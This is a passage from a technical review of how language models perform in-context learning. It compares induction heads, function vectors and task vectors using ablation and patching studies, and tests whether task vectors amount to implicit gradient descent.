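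*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested a similar idea with two rules, ABA and ABB, in which the third item repeats the first or the second. Earlier work had found that function-vector heads largely coincide with "symbolic induction heads", which continue patterns of abstract variables. Adding a function vector to zero-shot prompts in Gemma 2 2B raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. If the vector supplies what the symbolic induction heads normally produce, it should still work without them. When seven of these heads were ablated, accuracy with the vector stayed at 89% on ABB but fell to 65% on ABA, so the vector can replace them completely for ABB and partly for ABA. This supports the second conjecture for abstract patterns, but it is little evidence about antonyms or capitals, where the model also needs knowledge from its weights.

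### Recognising the labels and choosing among them

Yang, Cho and Inoue divide the heads differently, by what they contribute to the answer. They start from the distinction that Pan and colleagues drew between task recognition (identifying a familiar task) and task learning (picking up a new mapping). For task recognition, it makes no difference which label belongs to which input:

$$p\big(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) = p\big(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big).$$

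Task learning requires correct input-label pairs. With more than 16 demonstrations, the largest models Pan and colleagues tested did better with arbitrary but consistent labels than with familiar labels assigned at random. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that task recognition and task learning compete during training, and that models in which they competed more strongly were worse at in-context learning.

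Yang, Cho and Inoue look for each ability in the output $a$ of a head at the final position. Every label $y$ in the set of possible answers $Y$ has a row $u_y$ in the unembedding matrix, and together these rows span a small subspace. The task-recognition score is the length of the part of $a$ that lies in this subspace. The task-learning score measures how far $a$ favours the right label $y^*$ over the wrong ones, on average, relative to that length:

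$$\text{TR}(a) = \lVert P_Y\, a \rVert, \qquad \text{TL}(a) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\ a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P_Y\, a \rVert},$$

where $P_Y$ projects onto the subspace. Suppose that the labels are "positive" with $u = (1, 0, 0)$ and "negative" with $u = (0, 1, 0)$, and that "positive" is right.

| Head output | Effect on the labels | Task-recognition score | Task-learning score |
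|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 1) | Raises both equally | 4.24 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 4) | Raises "positive", lowers "negative" | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (−3, −3, 1) | Lowers both equally | 4.24 | 0 |

As the last row shows, a head that suppresses every possible answer gets the same task-recognition score as one that promotes them all, because a length has no sign. The task-learning score involves a division, so a head with a tiny effect can score as high as one with a large effect, provided that it points in the right direction. The scores therefore need support from ablations.

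### Results on classification and free generation

Yang, Cho and Inoue tested six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on seven text classification datasets, with eight demonstrations per prompt. In their main model, Llama 3 8B, induction heads overlapped much more with task-recognition heads than with task-learning heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for task recognition, but only around the top 50% for task learning, as expected by chance. Task-recognition heads attended more to the demonstrations' labels, while task-learning heads attended mostly to the query.

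To separate task recognition from task learning, they counted how often the model answered with any of the possible labels, right or wrong. In the intact model this share was nearly 100%. Removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads reduced it to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Removing the top 3% of task-learning heads reduced the share by only about 10% but accuracy by about 30%, bringing accuracy closer to random guessing among the labels. When induction heads were removed, the model mostly stopped giving any of the labels, much as it did without task-recognition heads.

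They also scrambled the letters of the demonstrated texts, which left the labels in the prompt but removed any usable relation between text and label. Removing task-learning heads then made almost no difference, while removing task-recognition heads still severely reduced performance. This is stronger evidence for the division between the two groups than the scores alone.

They summed the average outputs of the heads in each group and inserted the resulting vector into zero-shot prompts. The vector from task-recognition heads restored accuracy to about the level with demonstrations. The vector from task-learning heads helped much less, except in the two Qwen models, where it did equally well. However, this test puts task-learning heads at a disadvantage, because their outputs favour "positive" for some queries and "negative" for others. Averaging over many prompts removes much of that difference,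 and a single vector added to every query can hardly replace outputs that normally vary with the query.

Yang, Cho and Inoue tested free generation by asking the models to write positive or negative film reviews of up to 30 words. A language model rated the results for coherence and for the requested sentiment. The vector from task-learning heads gave higher ratings than the one from task-recognition heads, though in Yi-34B adding a vector lowered the average rating below that of the unmodified model. They found the same advantage for task-learning heads with book reviews and a much larger range of sentiments. They suggest that open-ended writing has no fixed set of answers to recognise, so success depends more on applying the demonstrated relation. But they selected the heads for the film reviews by their effect on just the words "positive" and "negative", and any text that reads like a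 proper review also gets a higher rating, so it is uncertain how much of the gain comes from a learned mapping.

### Where the two studies agree and differ

Both studies find that induction heads tend to resemble the heads that matter for few-shot tasks, and that removing them without further controls lowers accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the drop to the heads that also carry function vectors, while Yang, Cho and Inoue attribute it to the heads that help the model recognise the labels. Both explanations can be true, but the studies use the same terms with different meanings.

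The two studies differ most importantly in how they identify induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt use repeated random tokens, whereas Yang, Cho and Inoue add up a head's attention from the final colon to all the labels in real few-shot prompts. Many function-vector heads would probably score high on this second measure too, since they attend to the same places. Yang, Cho and Inoue also remove their induction heads without first excluding function-vector heads from the set, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that specialised induction heads matter little. They cite Yin and Steinhardt for a strong overlap between the two kinds of head, but Yin and Steinhardt found a correlation between the scores, with little or no overlap among the top-scoring heads.

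Task-recognition heads are also not the same as function-vector heads. The task-recognition score measures only what a head writes directly in the direction of the label words. A head that sends the relation "opposite" to later layers, which then produce "light", could have a high function-vector score even if its own output favours no particular answer. This may be why Yang, Cho and Inoue find task-recognition heads much deeper in the network than induction heads, while Yin and Steinhardt find function-vector heads only slightly deeper.

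The meaning of "task learning" has also changed. If a model is given film reviews with random labels and still labels a glowing review "positive", Pan and colleagues count this as task recognition, because the model relies on what it learned about sentiment in training. Yang, Cho and Inoue define a head that favours "positive" over "negative" in this case as a task-learning head, wherever its information comes from. Since these heads attend mostly to the query, many of them may just use knowledge from training to classify its sentiment. So finding such heads doesn't show that the model learned a new rule from the demonstrations.

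## Which tasks does each mechanism explain?

No single mechanism explains every in-context learning task. For six kinds of task, the table lists the mechanism that researchers have tested by intervening inside a model, the models they used, and the main gap in the explanation.

| Task | Mechanism with causal evidence | Models | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | Induction heads that copy tokens or whole words | Up to 8 billion parameters | What else in the network helps with copying |
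| Classification with fixed labels | Some heads raise all the possible labels, others favour one of them | Six models, 3 to 34 billion | Whether the choice of label comes from the demonstrations or from training |
| Word-to-word mappings | Task vectors and function vectors | Up to 70 billion | How later layers look up the answer |
| Rules the model has not met before | Heads that carry an operation, such as "add one" | Gemma 2 9B, with similar heads in three other models | Rules with conditions, and operations other than shifts |
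| Tasks with several parts | Separate vectors at different tokens, as a partial account | Gemma 3 and Qwen3, up to 27 billion | Counting, and how the parts fit together |
| Numerical regression | Only for the rule "add k" | Mainly Llama 3 8B | How models fit slopes and curves |

### Repeated text

The evidence that induction heads explain a task is strongest for copying. For example, Llama 2 7B could no longer repeat nonsense without its token-copying heads. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention in transformers, still cites Olsson and colleagues for the view that induction heads are a primary mechanism of in-context learning in general. That view is too broad if in-context learning means few-shot accuracy, because Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads.

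It is less clear what other components, such as the MLPs, contribute to copying, and why it can fail over long distances.

### Classification with fixed labels

If the only possible answers are "positive" and "negative", the model has to favour these two words over all others and then favour one of them. Yang, Cho and Inoue describe this as two movements of the hidden state. In a toy example with three coordinates, for "positive", "negative" and everything else, the hidden state might start at (1, 1, 3). Task-recognition heads might add (4, 4, 0), giving (5, 5, 3), which puts both labels ahead. Task-learning heads might then add (2, −2, 0), giving (7, 3, 3), which favours "positive". This fits their ablations, in which removing the task-recognition heads mostly stopped the model from giving labels, while removing the task-learning heads mainly led to wrong ones.

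The ablations don't show whether the direction of the second movement comes from the demonstrations or from training. The model needs the demonstrations when the labels are arbitrary, such as "Foo" and "Bar", but Crosbie and Shutova's ablations on those tasks didn't separate induction heads from function-vector heads, so the mechanism is uncertain.

### Word-to-word mappings

Task vectors and function vectors work best on antonyms, capitals, translations and past tenses, in models from GPT-J to Llama 2 70B. Even here, the results depend on the kind of mapping. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports these accuracies:

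| Type of task | No demonstrations | Task vector, no demonstrations | Three demonstrations, no vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 7% | 63% | 78% |
| Algorithmic | 14% | 85% | 82% |
| Translation | 9% | 62% | 68% |
| Linguistic | 13% | 83% | 86% |
| Two-way mappings | 10% | 42% | 56% |

The vector does worst on two-way mappings, such as prompts that mix a → A with B → b, though the model also has trouble with these when it is given demonstrations.

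These experiments show that the vector can trigger the task, but not how later layers combine it with the query. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) covers six word tasks in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its analyses suggest that models accumulate evidence in small subspaces of their activations and can solve the tasks there with simple algebra. *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* develops a similar theory of factual recall. Antonyms show that adding the same offset to every word can't be the whole explanation.

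### Known and unknown Markov chains

Models presumably learn most of these word mappings in training, but nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's training data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, avoided this problem by training two-layer transformers on a fixed set of K Markov chains. Each chain has ten states and its own random table of 100 transition probabilities. To predict the next state, a model can identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and use that chain's probabilities, which are stored in its weights. This takes few observations but fails on a new chain. The model can also estimate the probabilities from the sequence, which takes more observations but works for any chain.

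An induction head does the estimating, by averaging what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. A different circuit identifies known chains. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer doesn't look for matches but averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the last MLP, $\psi$, combines the average with the current state $s_n$ to predict the next one:

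$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

The average $\varphi_n$ is the task vector. It can work only if $\lambda$ is nonlinear. If $\lambda(a, b)$ were $u_a + w_b$, the pairs AB and BA would have the same average as AA and BB, and the model couldn't distinguish an alternating chain from a repeating one.

Linear probes suggest that the vector encodes how likely each known chain is, not the transition probabilities themselves. This agrees with the patching results, in which the vector selected a chain from memory.

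All the models begin by learning only how often each state occurs. What they do next depends on K and on how long they train:

| Number of chains K | Next mechanism | After long training |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Task vector | Task vector |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Induction head | Task vector |
| Above about 7,000 | Induction head | Induction head |

The first threshold depends on the relative speed of memorising and forming an induction head. The induction head takes about the same time to form for any K, but memorising takes longer when there are more chains. Below the threshold, memorising is faster, and once the model predicts well this way, the induction circuit receives little training signal. Close to the threshold, the outcome depends on chance. Among 64 models trained with K = 94 from different random starting points, some developed an induction head early and others had none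 after 50,000 training steps. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the speed of each process. Slowing down learning in the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorising by giving the last MLP the identity of the chain raised it tenfold.

The second threshold is probably a limit on capacity. When the number of chains is between the two thresholds, the induction head forms first, but the model gradually memorises the chains and switches to the task vector, which makes it better at predicting the training chains and worse at predicting new ones. With $K$ training chains, the delay before the model outperforms the induction strategy on those chains grows roughly as $(7000-K)^{-2}$, so it would be four times as long for 4,000 chains as for 1,000. The figure of 7,000 was extrapolated from such delays, and a second method gave about 5,000. In a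 simplified version of the circuit, the limit rose with the size of the task vector and fell by a factor of ten when the last MLP had one fewer hidden layer. Capacity therefore seems to be limited more by turning the vector into the right predictions than by recognising the chain.

Task vectors can also encode tasks that the model hasn't memorised. If the vector has room for all 100 transition probabilities and the model trains on enough chains, the same circuit learns to estimate new chains without an induction head. If the model trains on only a few chains, it memorises them even when the vector has room for all the probabilities. So finding a task vector in a language model doesn't by itself show whether the model recognised the task or estimated something new from the prompt.

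The values 94 and 7,000 apply only to this small architecture and this kind of data. A language model trains on some tasks millions of times and on others hardly ever, so it could plausibly use a task vector for country capitals and an induction head for an unfamiliar sequence in the same prompt.

### Rules the model has not met before

Language models see a lot of addition in training, but hardly any in which every answer is one too high. If the prompt is "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", the model could give the usual answer, 6, or follow the examples and give 7. Ye, Jia and Ren, in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them followed the examples more often when given more of them. Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 nearly always did so after eight examples. The off-by-one answer to the final problem never appeared among the answers in the examples,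 so the models couldn't have copied it.

To find the components responsible in Gemma 2 9B, Ye and colleagues used path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component that reads it. Path patching lets the change reach only a chosen target, such as the output logits or the values of one later head, so it can show which heads feed which. They ran the model on the off-by-one prompt but replaced chosen activations with those from the ordinary prompt "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=". If $F$ is the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7, the effect of a replacement is

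$$r = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{off-by-one}}}{F_{\text{off-by-one}} - F_{\text{ordinary}}}.$$

A value of 0 means nothing changed, and −100% means the model fully reverted to ordinary addition. Suppose $F$ is −3 on the off-by-one prompt and 5 on the ordinary one. One of the most important heads has an effect of −27%, which would raise $F$ from −3 to about −0.8.

Working backwards from the output, Ye and colleagues found three groups of heads, which they think work together as follows:

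1. At the first equals sign in "1+1=3", early layers prepare the ordinary answer, 2.
2. At the 3, previous-token heads look back at the equals sign and record that the answer differs from the expected one.
3. At the final equals sign, function induction heads attend to the earlier answers, collect this information and write "add one" into the residual stream.
4. Consolidation heads in the last two layers combine this with other information to produce 7.

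Path patching supports the connections between these heads, but it doesn't directly show that the previous-token heads compute a difference. If they do, the model computes the error between its own prediction and the demonstrated answer. Adding the average difference to the new sum would then give the same result as one gradient step on $b$ in the rule "answer = sum + $b$", starting from $b = 0$. But this wouldn't show repeated error correction, because the circuit could correct the rule once without comparing the corrected rule's predictions with the answers again.

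Given 16 examples, Gemma 2 9B solved 86% of the off-by-one problems. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs on ordinary addition, the score fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

Researchers also added the heads' outputs to simple prompts such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. One head made the number after the input more likely, another made the number before it less likely, a third made all larger digits more likely, and a fourth made the input itself less likely. No single head performed the whole operation, but the combined output of nine heads favoured the next number.

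Function induction heads therefore combine the search of an induction head with the output of a function vector, but they are not the heads that Todd and colleagues found. In Llama 2 7B, the function induction heads are in layers 29 to 31, while the function-vector heads are all before layer 20. Ye and colleagues suggest that late heads take over when a task has a second step that must follow the first, which here is the ordinary sum.

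Gemma 2 9B uses the same six heads in other tasks that change a familiar answer:

| Task | Ordinary answer | Changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-by-two addition | 4+3=7 | 4+3=9 |
| Shifted multiple choice | B | C |
| Caesar cipher | c → c | c → e |
| Base-8 addition | 13+35=48 | 13+35=50 |

Ablating the heads lowered accuracy on the changed version of every task, and the model mostly went back to giving the ordinary answers. It still gave some changed answers on multiple choice and the cipher, so other components must contribute to those two tasks.

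Base-8 addition also shows a limit of the mechanism. The answer to 60+16 is 76 in both base 8 and base 10, whereas 25+16 is 43 in base 8 and 41 in base 10. A model therefore has to learn when to change the base-10 answer as well as how. The model made the right adjustment in 14% of cases where only the last digit needed changing and in 16% of cases where both digits did. It seems to have learned something like "sometimes add two" without learning when to do it.

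All these tasks involve some kind of shift, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that the mechanism works for every function. They traced the circuit on prompts with only four examples, where the model was right 33% of the time, and they acknowledge that the circuit is incomplete.

### Tasks with several parts

A task can require several answers, such as the antonym of one word and the translation of the next. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues tested such tasks on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They took a task vector from the colon just before the answer and patched it into a zero-shot prompt. The vector could sometimes support the whole answer if the task was to apply one operation to several words, but it mostly produced only the first part if each word needed a different operation. They found similar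 results in Qwen3.

Vectors for the later parts form at the comma before the corresponding answer, so the models apparently prepare each later part when they reach it. But patching the commas alone didn't fully restore the later parts, and Li and colleagues think the information is spread over the colon and the commas. *One Task Vector Is Not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2025), a larger study, also found that complex tasks rely on several vectors for different subtasks. One vector therefore doesn't fully summarize a compound task, although each part may still have its own.

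Counting is harder to explain. In two of the 14 simple tasks, the model had to count the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. Accuracy rose with more demonstrations, but even a vector from a prompt with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of that accuracy in all three Gemma models. Function vectors didn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a vector at one token and one layer can't supply. Most of their interventions were of this kind, so patching several layers might work better.

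Negation lets us compare a simple task with a harder one on the same sentences. In "I do not call customer service often", the negating word is "not", and its scope, the part of the sentence it affects, is "call customer service often". In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave GPT-J and Qwen3-4B ten demonstrations of how to find either the negating word or its scope in sentences from reviews. In the scope task, tags already marked the negating word.

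| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 65% | 65% |
| Find the negating word | 62% | 64% |
| Write out the scope | 57% | 76% |
| Put brackets around the scope | 23% | 70% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 25% | 33% |
| Mark each word with 0 or 1 | 0% | 0% |

Yanaka and Yamamoto then replaced the demonstrations with a function vector or a task vector, using only queries that the model had answered correctly with demonstrations. When the task was to find the negating word, the best vectors recovered about 90% of the answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. When the task was to find the scope of the negation, they recovered between 0 and 50%, depending on the format, and task vectors usually did better than function vectors.

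This may be because most scope answers are several words long. But in GPT-J the vectors had little effect even when the answer was only the last word of the scope, so length can't be the only problem. Finding the negating word is also an easy task for a vector to trigger, because the only negating words in the sentences were "not", "no" and "n't". A simple baseline scored 65%, about the same as the models did with demonstrations. The high recovery rate shows that a vector can trigger a search for such words, but it is little evidence of whether the model represents negation.

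Other work traces the intermediate steps of arithmetic. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a small transformer trained to look up the values of variables and add them. A modified induction head retrieves the values and a later MLP computes the sum, so induction can supply the inputs to a computation as well as the final answer. Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues, in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, examined four pretrained models with about 7 to 12 billion parameters. For prompts requiring the sum of three numbers, they isolated representations of partial sums. Neither study tests whether one vector could replace the demonstrations of a multi-step task.

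### Numerical regression

Regression is where the theory of implicit optimization started, and it is also where language models perform most like a fitting procedure. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave 12 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 50 examples of input numbers and an output, then asked for the output of a new input. In one test, the output depended on only one of three inputs. The average errors over 100 datasets were:

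| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

The models also did well on curves. To reduce the chance that the models had seen the function in training, Vacareanu and colleagues made up new ones, such as

$$y = x + 10\sin\!\left(\tfrac{5\pi x}{100}\right) + 10\cos\!\left(\tfrac{6\pi x}{100}\right).$$

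Eight of the ten best methods on this function were language models. They were weaker on data generated by random neural networks, but usually still beat simple baselines such as predicting the average.

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 consistently beat nearest-neighbour regression on the linear datasets, so copying or averaging the outputs of similar examples doesn't explain their accuracy. The small error of Claude 3 Opus suggests that it fits something close to the true line, but Vacareanu and colleagues studied only the models' answers, which aren't enough to identify the method. The models' explanations of their predictions aren't reliable evidence of the method either, because they sometimes didn't match the predicted numbers.

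Most mechanistic work on regression uses models trained specifically for it. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), for example, analyses a single layer of softmax attention that receives the examples as vectors. Language models read each number as text and write the answer token by token, so they may well use another method. Experiments with small models also show why a task vector is harder to extract for regression than for antonyms. In the linear problems of Yang, Lin and colleagues, two functions can have almost identical weights. Even in a model trained to form a task vector, patching worked as well as ordinary in-context learning only when the vectors were averaged over five prompts.

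The closest result in a pretrained model is for a rule with one unknown, $y = x + k$. *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin et al., 2025) tested Llama 3 8B on prompts such as "5 → 8, 1 → 4, 2 →", with values of $k$ from 1 to 30. The query contains only $x$, so the model has to infer $k$ from the examples. With five examples, it was right 87% of the time.

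Hu and colleagues searched for heads whose outputs, when added to zero-shot prompts, make the model perform the task. They optimised a coefficient between 0 and 1 for each of the 1,024 heads and penalised the total so that most coefficients became zero. The 33 remaining heads gave 85% accuracy. Heads ranked by the method of Todd and colleagues gave only 31%, or 5% with the usual ten heads. Function-vector heads should therefore not be assumed to be the same for every task.

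Most of the 33 heads seem to carry only the format. When Hu and colleagues replaced the outputs of 30 of them with averages over all values of $k$, the vector still gave 79% accuracy, so the other three heads must carry most of the information about $k$. In ordinary prompts with five examples, averaging out these three heads reduced accuracy from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to other sets of three from the 33 almost always left accuracy at 86% or more. The model still solves almost half of the problems without the three heads, so it doesn't rely on them alone.

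Each head represents $k$ in six dimensions. Four of them vary periodically, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and track the last digit, so they have the same values for 3, 13 and 23. The other two change slowly with $k$ and distinguish between numbers that share a last digit.

When the signal the heads extract from one example contains an error, the signals from later examples often point in the opposite direction and partly cancel it, so the heads aren't just averaging. Few other results on pretrained models resemble error correction as closely. However, the model could cancel a faulty estimate of $k$ without predicting an output, comparing it with the demonstrated one and updating the rule. It might also be choosing among 30 familiar operations, from "add 1" to "add 30", in which case these results don't show how it would fit a slope or a curve.

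### The large models of 2026

None of these analyses used the largest models of 2026. The largest models in the causal experiments on few-shot tasks have about 70 billion parameters, such as OPT-66B, Llama 2 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. One of the more recent studies, *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), identified attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B that matter for matching descriptions to labels. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), the open model GLM-5.3 has 744 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, of which 104 billion are active at a time.

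Architecture is an obstacle as well as size. In Kimi K3, three out of four attention layers compress the earlier text into a running state of fixed size. These layers don't store a separate key and value for every earlier token, so the usual induction score, an average of attention weights on particular tokens, doesn't directly apply to them. Other large models, including the 375-billion-parameter K2-Horizon, still use full attention, so researchers could in principle test them with the existing methods. Architecture may well affect the results, as it did in the looped and grown models of Kapl and colleagues.

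## Could a task vector still be the result of implicit optimization?

A task vector passes the first test for implicit optimization fairly easily, because it is a quantity in the model's activations that, together with the later layers, defines a rule the model applies to the query. To pass the other two tests, the model must have measured an error on the demonstrations and used it to update the vector. Patching can't show whether this happened because it starts from a finished vector. Several theories try to explain how the vector is formed by connecting task vectors to gradient descent.

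### One demonstration blended from many

Dong, Jiang and colleagues propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector acts as a single artificial demonstration, which the model blends from the real ones. They started from regression transformers with linear attention, similar to those of von Oswald and colleagues, but put an empty token between each input and output to stand in for the arrow. They then looked for weights at which the training loss is flat, as it is when training has converged. At some of these, the first layer joins each input to its output and also writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations at every arrow. With inputs $x_i$, outputs $y_i$ and weights $\beta_i$, the vector at an arrow is, up to scale factors,

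$$z = \Big(\sum_i \beta_i x_i,\ \sum_i \beta_i y_i\Big) = (\bar x, \bar y).$$

The remaining layers run GD++, the variant of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues found. Dong and colleagues trained their own models, and the weights closely matched this structure.

If $z$ is patched into a zero-shot prompt, $(\bar x, \bar y)$ is the only demonstration the model has. One gradient step from zero then gives, up to the step size,

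$$W' = \bar y\,\bar x^{\top}.$$

This matrix has rank one, so for any query $x$, the prediction $W'x = \bar y\,(\bar x \cdot x)$ is a multiple of $\bar y$.

Suppose that the task is to swap $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and that the prompt shows one example in each direction. A gradient step on the two separate examples gives the first matrix below, which swaps them correctly. Averaging the examples first gives $\bar x = \bar y = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and therefore the second matrix:

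$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second matrix sends both queries to $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, so the two possible answers tie and the model can only guess.

The limit holds for any pair of nonzero vectors. If $W = uv^{\top}$ satisfies $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$, then $x$ and $y$ are both multiples of $u$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x, $ so $c$ must be 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore swap $x$ and $y$ only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

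Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B with tasks that map in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". They expected task vectors to fail on these tasks but to work on copying, where $y = x$, and on antonyms, which they treat as $y = -x$.

| Task | Ten demonstrations | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase ↔ uppercase | 100% | 55% |
| Present ↔ gerund | 80% | 41% |
| Singular ↔ plural | 76% | 51% |
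| English ↔ Italian | 70% | 47% |
| Present ↔ past | 52% | 33% |
| Copying letters | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

The results fit the prediction. When the task ran in only one direction, the vector scored 91% on uppercasing and 99% on lowercasing. On the mixed task, the model could still find the right letter but confused uppercase with lowercase.

### Does the failure point to gradient descent?

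Taken literally, the rank-one limit rules out far more than swaps. Turning "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" requires two different outputs, but a rank-one matrix can only produce multiples of a single vector. Copying a whole alphabet is also impossible, because the proof applies to each pair of letters separately. The task vector works on both tasks, so another part of the network must supply the identity of the letter.

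But once the network supplies the letter, the limit no longer follows. Suppose that the first coordinate stands for the letter and the second for its case, so that "a" is $(1,-1)$ and "A" is $(1,1)$. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

swaps them, and it differs from plain copying only by a rank-one matrix. A model that copies the query by default could therefore swap cases with a rank-one change.

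A score of about 50% also has simpler explanations. Researchers extract a task vector using a dummy query, and if that query is lowercase, the hidden state at the arrow may encode "to uppercase" instead of "swap the case". Such a vector would be right for roughly half of the new queries. One could test this by sorting the errors by the case of the dummy query. Alternatively, the model may have separate vectors for uppercasing and lowercasing but none for choosing between them, which would fit the finding by Tikhonov and colleagues that complex tasks rely on several vectors. Success on antonyms doesn't require $y = -x$ either, since "give the opposite" is a single familiar operation that works in both directions.

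Dong and colleagues also patched a separate vector into every arrow of a few-shot prompt. With four demonstrations, this raised the accuracy of Llama-13B on two-way tasks from 67.2% to 72.5%, while patching only the last arrow gave 70.4%. The improvement could mean that the model has more demonstrations to fit, or that several vectors hold more information than one. The failure on two-way tasks is therefore decent evidence that one vector holds too little information, but it isn't evidence that the model uses the vector for gradient descent.

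Some separate evidence supports the idea of a blended demonstration. In a language model, the final arrow draws on all the demonstrated outputs just before the layer where patching works best. The ICLR 2026 version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* states the conjecture more broadly, saying that a task vector represents a single demonstration "distilled" from the originals.

Even if the conjecture is correct, the task vector is data that an optimizer uses, not the result of optimization. In the linear models, the weights $\beta_i$ depend on the positions of the demonstrations, not on how badly a provisional rule fits them. The vectors also didn't lower the in-context learning error in these models. According to the theory, they become useful when training randomly drops tokens, because they serve as a backup copy of the demonstrations.

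### Context as a change to the weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025; revised June 2026) makes a more general argument that applies to ordinary softmax attention. It shows that removing the context from a transformer layer's input and suitably changing the layer's MLP weights leaves its output exactly the same.

The derivation is short if one leaves out the residual connections, which add each component's input to its output. For a given query, let $a$ be the output of attention without the context and $a_C$ the output with it. The MLP begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix $W$. To remove the context without changing the result, we need an update with $(W + \Delta W)a = Wa_C$. The smallest one is

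$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2},$$

since multiplying it by $a$ gives $W(a_C - a)$. It is the product of a column and a row, so it has rank one.

For example, take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = (2, 0), \qquad a_C = (2, 4).$$

Without the context, $Wa = (2,0)$, and with it, $Wa_C = (6,4)$. The difference is $(4,4)$, so the update and the new matrix are

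$$\Delta W = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the new matrix by $(2,0)$ gives $(6,4)$, as required.

If a second query gives $a = (0,2)$ and the context again adds $(0,4)$, the MLP should again receive an extra $(4,4)$. The first query's update adds nothing here because its second column is zero, so the second query needs its own update. Adding the two updates works for both queries, but for a third query with $a = (2,2)$ the sum contributes $(8,8)$ instead of $(4,4)$, and no single matrix works for all three.

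Adding the constant $(4,4)$ does work for all three, and this is much closer to what researchers do when they add a task vector. With residual connections, the exact formula also changes a bias by $a_C - a$, and Dherin and colleagues compare this change to task vectors and function vectors. In general, the change depends on the query too. If it is nearly the same for every query, one vector can replace the context, and the patching experiments suggest this is often roughly true for simple tasks. The formula doesn't show how attention produced $a_C$.

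The identity also holds in deep networks. In a ten-layer transformer that Dherin and colleagues trained on regression, the two ways of computing the output agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every layer and every token position, with a separate update for each position, and to a more realistic treatment of residual connections and layer normalisation. They tested the extension only on regression and suggest language models as the next step.

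### Why the identity isn't evidence of error correction

This identity has the same weakness as the one Dai and colleagues used, because it holds whatever the context contains. For the shuffled-label prompt "hot → down, up → cold, dark →", it gives updates that reproduce the model's answer, right or wrong. Dherin and colleagues stress that it holds for any prompt and any weights, even in an untrained network.

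They also use "implicit" in a different sense than "implicit optimization" does. They state that the network never computes the weight update, which is part of a different computation that would have given the same output. The three tests concern the steps the network carries out, so a mathematical equivalence can't satisfy them.

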